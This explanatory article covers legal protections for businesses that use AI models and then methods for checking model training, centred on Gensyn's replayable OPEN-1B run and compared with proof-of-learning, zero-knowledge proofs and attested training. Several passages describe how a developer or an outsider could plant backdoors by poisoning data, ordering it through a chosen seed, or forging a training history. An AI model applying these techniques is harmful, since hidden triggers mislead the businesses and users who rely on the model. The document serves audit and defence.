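The indemnity's exclusions matter just as much. An indemnity would be worth little to the retailer if it stopped applying whenever a customer edited an answer, fine-tuned the model or combined it with other software, since a support desk may do all three. The retailer should also check whether it loses protection by switching off a filter or pasting in text it had no right to use. An indemnity limited to copyright would not help if the model gave dangerous advice about a product.

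Open weights usually come with a licence instead of a negotiated contract. Apache 2.0, a common one, allows commercial use but supplies the model "as is", without any warranty that using it won't infringe somebody's rights. It also largely excludes the developer's liability for damages. If the retailer ran such a model on its own servers and the publisher sued, the retailer would have to pay for its own defence.

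| | Hosted model with an indemnity | Open weights under Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise that the model doesn't infringe | Depends on the contract | None |
| Who defends the retailer | The provider, unless an exclusion applies | The retailer |
| Who pays if the retailer loses | The provider, within the contract's limits | The retailer, unless it has insurance |

The retailer could also rent the open weights from a reseller. Cooley notes that companies that host other developers' models may offer contractual protections of their own. Such a promise is worth only what the reseller can pay, so one from a large cloud company would be worth much more than one from a shadow API run by someone whose identity can't be verified.

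Many developers write their own licences, which can create a separate risk. Cooley warns that some restrict commercial use, require the developer's branding, or forbid customers to train a competing model on the model's answers. The retailer could break such a licence even if the developer had the right to use all of the training data.

### Whether customers have had to pay

A court could in principle hold a business liable for using a model that its developer trained unlawfully, even if the model never reproduced any of its training data. Apparently no court has done so. Cooley writes that lawsuits over training data generally involve developers rather than the businesses that use their models, and in *Bartz* only Anthropic had to pay. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the law is unsettled and businesses sometimes resolve disputes privately.

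A company that downloads weights may be slightly more exposed to copyright claims than one that rents a model, because it makes and keeps its own copy of the weights. If a court decided that the weights contained unlawful copies of books, the downloader would have those copies on its server, while the hosted customer would have only the model's answers. For now, liability for a developer's training data is a theoretical risk for both. A retailer with a limited legal budget has more reason to worry about what its model shows to customers, and could have its software block long passages that match published books.

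## OPEN-1B: a training run that outsiders can check

A business can search the training data of a fully open model, but it must still trust that the developer trained the weights only on this data. A dishonest developer could publish clean data and release weights trained on that data plus a few hundred poisoned documents.

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a small model whose training outsiders can repeat exactly, one step at a time. They can check the training by repeating it and comparing the weights. This check doesn't work for ordinary models, even when the developer is honest.

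### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Because computers round after nearly every operation, the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

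A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and different chips combine the parts in different orders, so their results can differ. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes of mismatches. Some chips treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero, while others keep them. Different types of chip generate different random numbers from the same starting value, or *seed*. The software may also deliver the training text in a different order if the number of chips changes.

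Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so these tiny differences accumulate. Even if the developer was honest, a rerun ends with different weights, so a checker can't tell from a mismatch whether the developer cheated. Most training software has a "deterministic" mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine.

Repeating a large run would also be expensive. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a run like that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

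### What outsiders can learn from OLMo, Apertus and Marin

Outsiders can usefully check a fully open model without reproducing it exactly. According to Zingg and colleagues, users can inspect the code that selects and orders the training text, which matters because a developer can poison a model through the order alone. Users can also retrain part of the model and see whether the result is close to the published one. But a backdoor may need only a few documents, so a close result doesn't rule one out.

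Inspection also reveals gaps in the open record. In one stage of Apertus's training, the developers used text written by models, and a language model helped score it against a Swiss charter of values for AI. Users can examine that text but may not know how the models that produced it were trained.

The largest open run so far is Open Athena's Marin 535B, which has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. It finished its general training, on 18 trillion tokens, on November 5, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). Hall explains in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that the team publicly documented the design, the data and the predicted results. Open Athena also linked to a page where anyone could follow the run live (*Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026).

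Outsiders could therefore watch the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and compare it with a forecast the team had made in advance. They could also see when the team changed the mix of data. This makes it harder to invent a whole training history afterwards, but it would not expose 250 poisoned documents among 18 trillion tokens, because they would hardly change the average loss.

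### What Gensyn released

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some code, science and mathematics. The company published the weights, the complete training dataset, the code and a *checkpoint*, or saved copy of the model, from every 100 steps. It also published a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a program that replays any step on an ordinary computer.

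The replay gives identical results on NVIDIA chips, Apple computers and ordinary processors because Gensyn's software library, RepOps, makes them follow the same arithmetic rules. It adds numbers in a fixed order. When it calculates *a* × *b* + *c*, it rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's graphics chips turn the tiniest numbers into zero, so RepOps makes the other machines do the same.

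RepOps calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the numbers are the same no matter how many processors share the work. The order of the training text also depends only on the seed and the list of files. This lets one computer reconstruct exactly the text that 48 chips processed during the original run.

### Replaying one disputed step

At each step, the training software processes a batch of text and calculates a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight. A very large gradient can damage the model, so Gensyn had a rule to skip five updates whenever the gradient's overall size exceeded 5. The size exceeded 5 only twice, including at step 43,737, when it reached 6.88.

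Suppose someone suspects that Gensyn added undisclosed documents around that step. They download the checkpoint from step 43,700 and replay the next 37 steps. For each step, the program rebuilds the batch from the published data. A batch at this stage contains 1,152 passages of 4,096 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens in total.

In the original run, six machines with eight chips each shared this work. The sceptic's computer does each chip's share in turn. It adds the results from each machine's eight chips, then combines the six machines' totals in the same order as the original run. It hashes the outcome of every step and compares that hash with the one Gensyn published.

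An undisclosed document would almost certainly change the gradient, so the hashes would stop matching at the step where Gensyn used it. If all 37 match, the published text produced the large gradient. To look for what caused it, the sceptic could read the roughly 3,500 documents in the batch. The sceptic could also replay five more steps to confirm that Gensyn followed its rule.

The replay is slow but affordable. On one machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, Gensyn's software processed 42,100 tokens a second. At the same speed per chip, a single H100 would need

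4,718,592 / (42,100 / 8) = 897 seconds,

or about 15 minutes per step and nine hours for all 37. A home computer would take much longer. Replaying the whole run on one H100 would take about 2.4 years.

Gensyn therefore wants many people to share the work. The checkpoints divide the run into 810 stretches, so 810 people with an H100 each could check the whole run in about two days. Someone who replayed only 81 stretches at random would have a 10% chance of including any particular bad step, and one bad step near the end could be enough for a developer to edit in a backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues write that the run's final hash "definitively proves" that Gensyn trained the model as declared. This is true only once people have checked every stretch and matched the released weights to the final hash.

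The hashes also help when two people replay the run and get different final weights. They can compare their hashes from the halfway point, then keep halving the remaining stretch. They need at most 17 comparisons to find the first of the 80,957 steps where their hashes differ, and a referee then has to recompute only that step. *Verde* (2025), earlier work from Gensyn, proposes such a referee for cases where a customer pays several companies to do the same training. This works only if at least one of the companies is honest.

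### What exact matching costs

On all 48 chips, ordinary software processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second as Gensyn's without hashing, and 6.7 times as many when Gensyn's hashed at every step, as it did in the real run. Gensyn took 27.8 days to train on text that ordinary software could have processed in about four. The company expects to eliminate most of the time spent on hashing by doing it on the graphics chips.

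Gensyn also did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits because its 16-bit version would have been even slower. This probably made the model worse. Its final loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the same design trained with ordinary 16-bit software, which means its perplexity was about 22% higher.

OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on ten standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an Ai2 model of similar size. It was clearly ahead on only one, a set of science questions. It solved 1.5% of the school mathematics problems in another test, while OLMo solved 3.3%. Donaghy and colleagues point out that OLMo learned from ten times as much text. Neither version had yet learned to follow instructions, so the retailer couldn't put either in charge of refunds.

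### Four other ways to check training

**Full retraining.** Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, reproduced training runs exactly across three types of NVIDIA chip. They trained in higher precision than needed, rounded the intermediate results and gave the auditor a record of certain rounding decisions. The largest model they tried was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run.

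**Proof-of-learning.** Hengrui Jia and others proposed this less computation-heavy method in 2021. The developer saves checkpoints and a record of the data, and a checker recomputes some of the stretches between checkpoints. Because different machines round differently, the checker must accept results that are close but not identical. A cheat who already has the finished weights could exploit this tolerance by inventing a training history with checkpoints so close together that every change falls within the allowed error. Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile to rely on, citing *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*, a 2023 paper by Congyu Fang, Jia and others.

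**Zero-knowledge proofs.** These prove mathematically that somebody did a calculation correctly, without revealing the private data that went into it. A company like OpenAI could use them to prove a claim about its training without publishing the data or weights. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an estimate that proving a training run would add about 500,000 times the cost of the training. The largest example they describe is one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion parameters, which took about 250 seconds to prove. Existing systems also prove a version of the calculation in exact arithmetic, which differs slightly from what the chips did.

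Some researchers save time by proving less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model predicts passages chosen for an audit. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof doesn't depend on how long training lasted, but it can't show what data the developer used. *ZKPROV* (2025) proposes a proof that a designated authority approved the dataset, so the customer would have to trust that authority.

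Attested training uses secure hardware to sign a record of the training run, much as attested serving does for a model that answers customers. The chip signs a hash of the training program, and the program records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. Nobody has to repeat the run, but the customer again has to trust the hardware. Zingg and colleagues say researchers have shown this only for small models and fine-tuning.

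| Method | What it proves | Cost | Largest demonstration | Whom the customer still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, as with OPEN-1B | The published data and code produced the weights, once people have checked every step | Training 5 to 7 times slower, plus the replay | 1.61 billion parameters | Gensyn's software and the people who check |
| Full retraining with exact matching | The same | At least one more complete run | 117 million parameters | The auditor, unless the customer retrains the model |
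| Proof-of-learning | That the developer's record is plausible | Storage, plus a partial replay | Small image-recognition models | The developer, who could forge the record |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a stated calculation was correct | About 500,000 times the training, by one estimate | One fine-tuning step at 13 billion parameters | The proof software, and whoever vouches for the data |
| Attested training | That a known program turned known data into these weights | Secure chips throughout the run | Small models and fine-tuning | The chip's manufacturer |

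Researchers disagree about how soon secure hardware will be ready. Zingg and colleagues think its limits may soon disappear, because NVIDIA has added secure hardware features to its AI chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect specially designed chips to take six to ten years. They are writing about international treaties, where a government might refuse to rely on a foreign chip company. A retailer that already trusts NVIDIA's chips with its customers' data could accept a lower standard.

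A developer could also sign a statement about how it trained the model. Tan and colleagues recommend signing a record of the datasets, code, settings and random seeds, tied to the hash of the finished file. Signing such a record takes little effort and would help an investigator after something went wrong, but the record could still be false.

### What a perfect check leaves open

OPEN-1B could contain a backdoor even if people successfully replayed every training step. Gensyn combined four public datasets, relied mainly on their creators' quality filters and added three simple filters of its own. If a stranger had planted 250 poisoned documents in one of those datasets, Gensyn would have trained on them unknowingly, and every hash would still match when the training was replayed.

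Searching the collection's 332 million documents might not reveal the poison, because Zingg and colleagues cite a technique that keeps a harmful ability encrypted until the trigger appears. The replay would be more useful if somebody discovered a trigger another way. They could then search for documents containing it, work out when the model was trained on them, and test the checkpoints from before and after.

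A dishonest developer might also try many random seeds and keep the one that put the training text in the most harmful order. OPEN-1B's seed is 42, which programmers often use as a default, so there is little reason for suspicion. As a stronger safeguard for future models, Zingg and colleagues suggest that the developer first publish a hash of the dataset, then use a public source of random numbers to select and order the text.

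The checker also depends on Gensyn's RepOps software, which Donaghy and colleagues call "proprietary". Both the original run and the replay use RepOps, so a hidden flaw in it could make both go wrong in the same way, and the hashes would still match. A second program, written independently to the same rules, would make the check more convincing. Gensyn has a commercial interest in this technology because it also offers a tool for rerunning models and checking their output, which Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe on the company's website.

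The replay covers only the general training. A company that turned OPEN-1B into a support model would have to train it further, and outsiders couldn't use the published hashes to check that stage.

### The distance to models that businesses use

Kimi K3 has about 1,700 times as many parameters as OPEN-1B. The amount of computing is a better measure of how hard a run would be to repeat. A common rule is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each token and each parameter in use:

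| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with OPEN-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | 1.61 billion | 400 billion | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | About 640 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | About 15 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About 10,000 times |

If Meta had accepted Gensyn's fivefold slowdown for Llama, a run costing $60 million to $120 million would have cost $300 million to $600 million. An ordinary computer also couldn't replay a single step of such a run. Gensyn's method keeps about 10 bytes per parameter between steps, which is 16 gigabytes for OPEN-1B and would be 28 terabytes for a model the size of Kimi K3.

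Making a training run exactly repeatable slows it much less if the checker uses the same kind of chip as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found a slowdown of only 1.6% to 8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s, which a checker could rent. Some ways of dividing a larger model among chips still can't be made exactly repeatable without slowing training a lot.

The same researchers want to combine this kind of repetition with zero-knowledge proofs. The developer would commit to its data and starting weights in advance, and an auditor's device would record the traffic between machines. The auditor would then demand proofs for randomly chosen steps. In June 2026, the researchers estimated that a working version was about three years away and listed 13 unsolved problems. Their design doesn't yet cover models such as Kimi K2 and Marin 535B, which use only some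 of their parameters for each token.

A business that insists on open data may already have to accept a weaker model. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) says everything needed to reproduce Open Athena's 67-billion-parameter model, Snowball, is public. By his team's own tests, it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.
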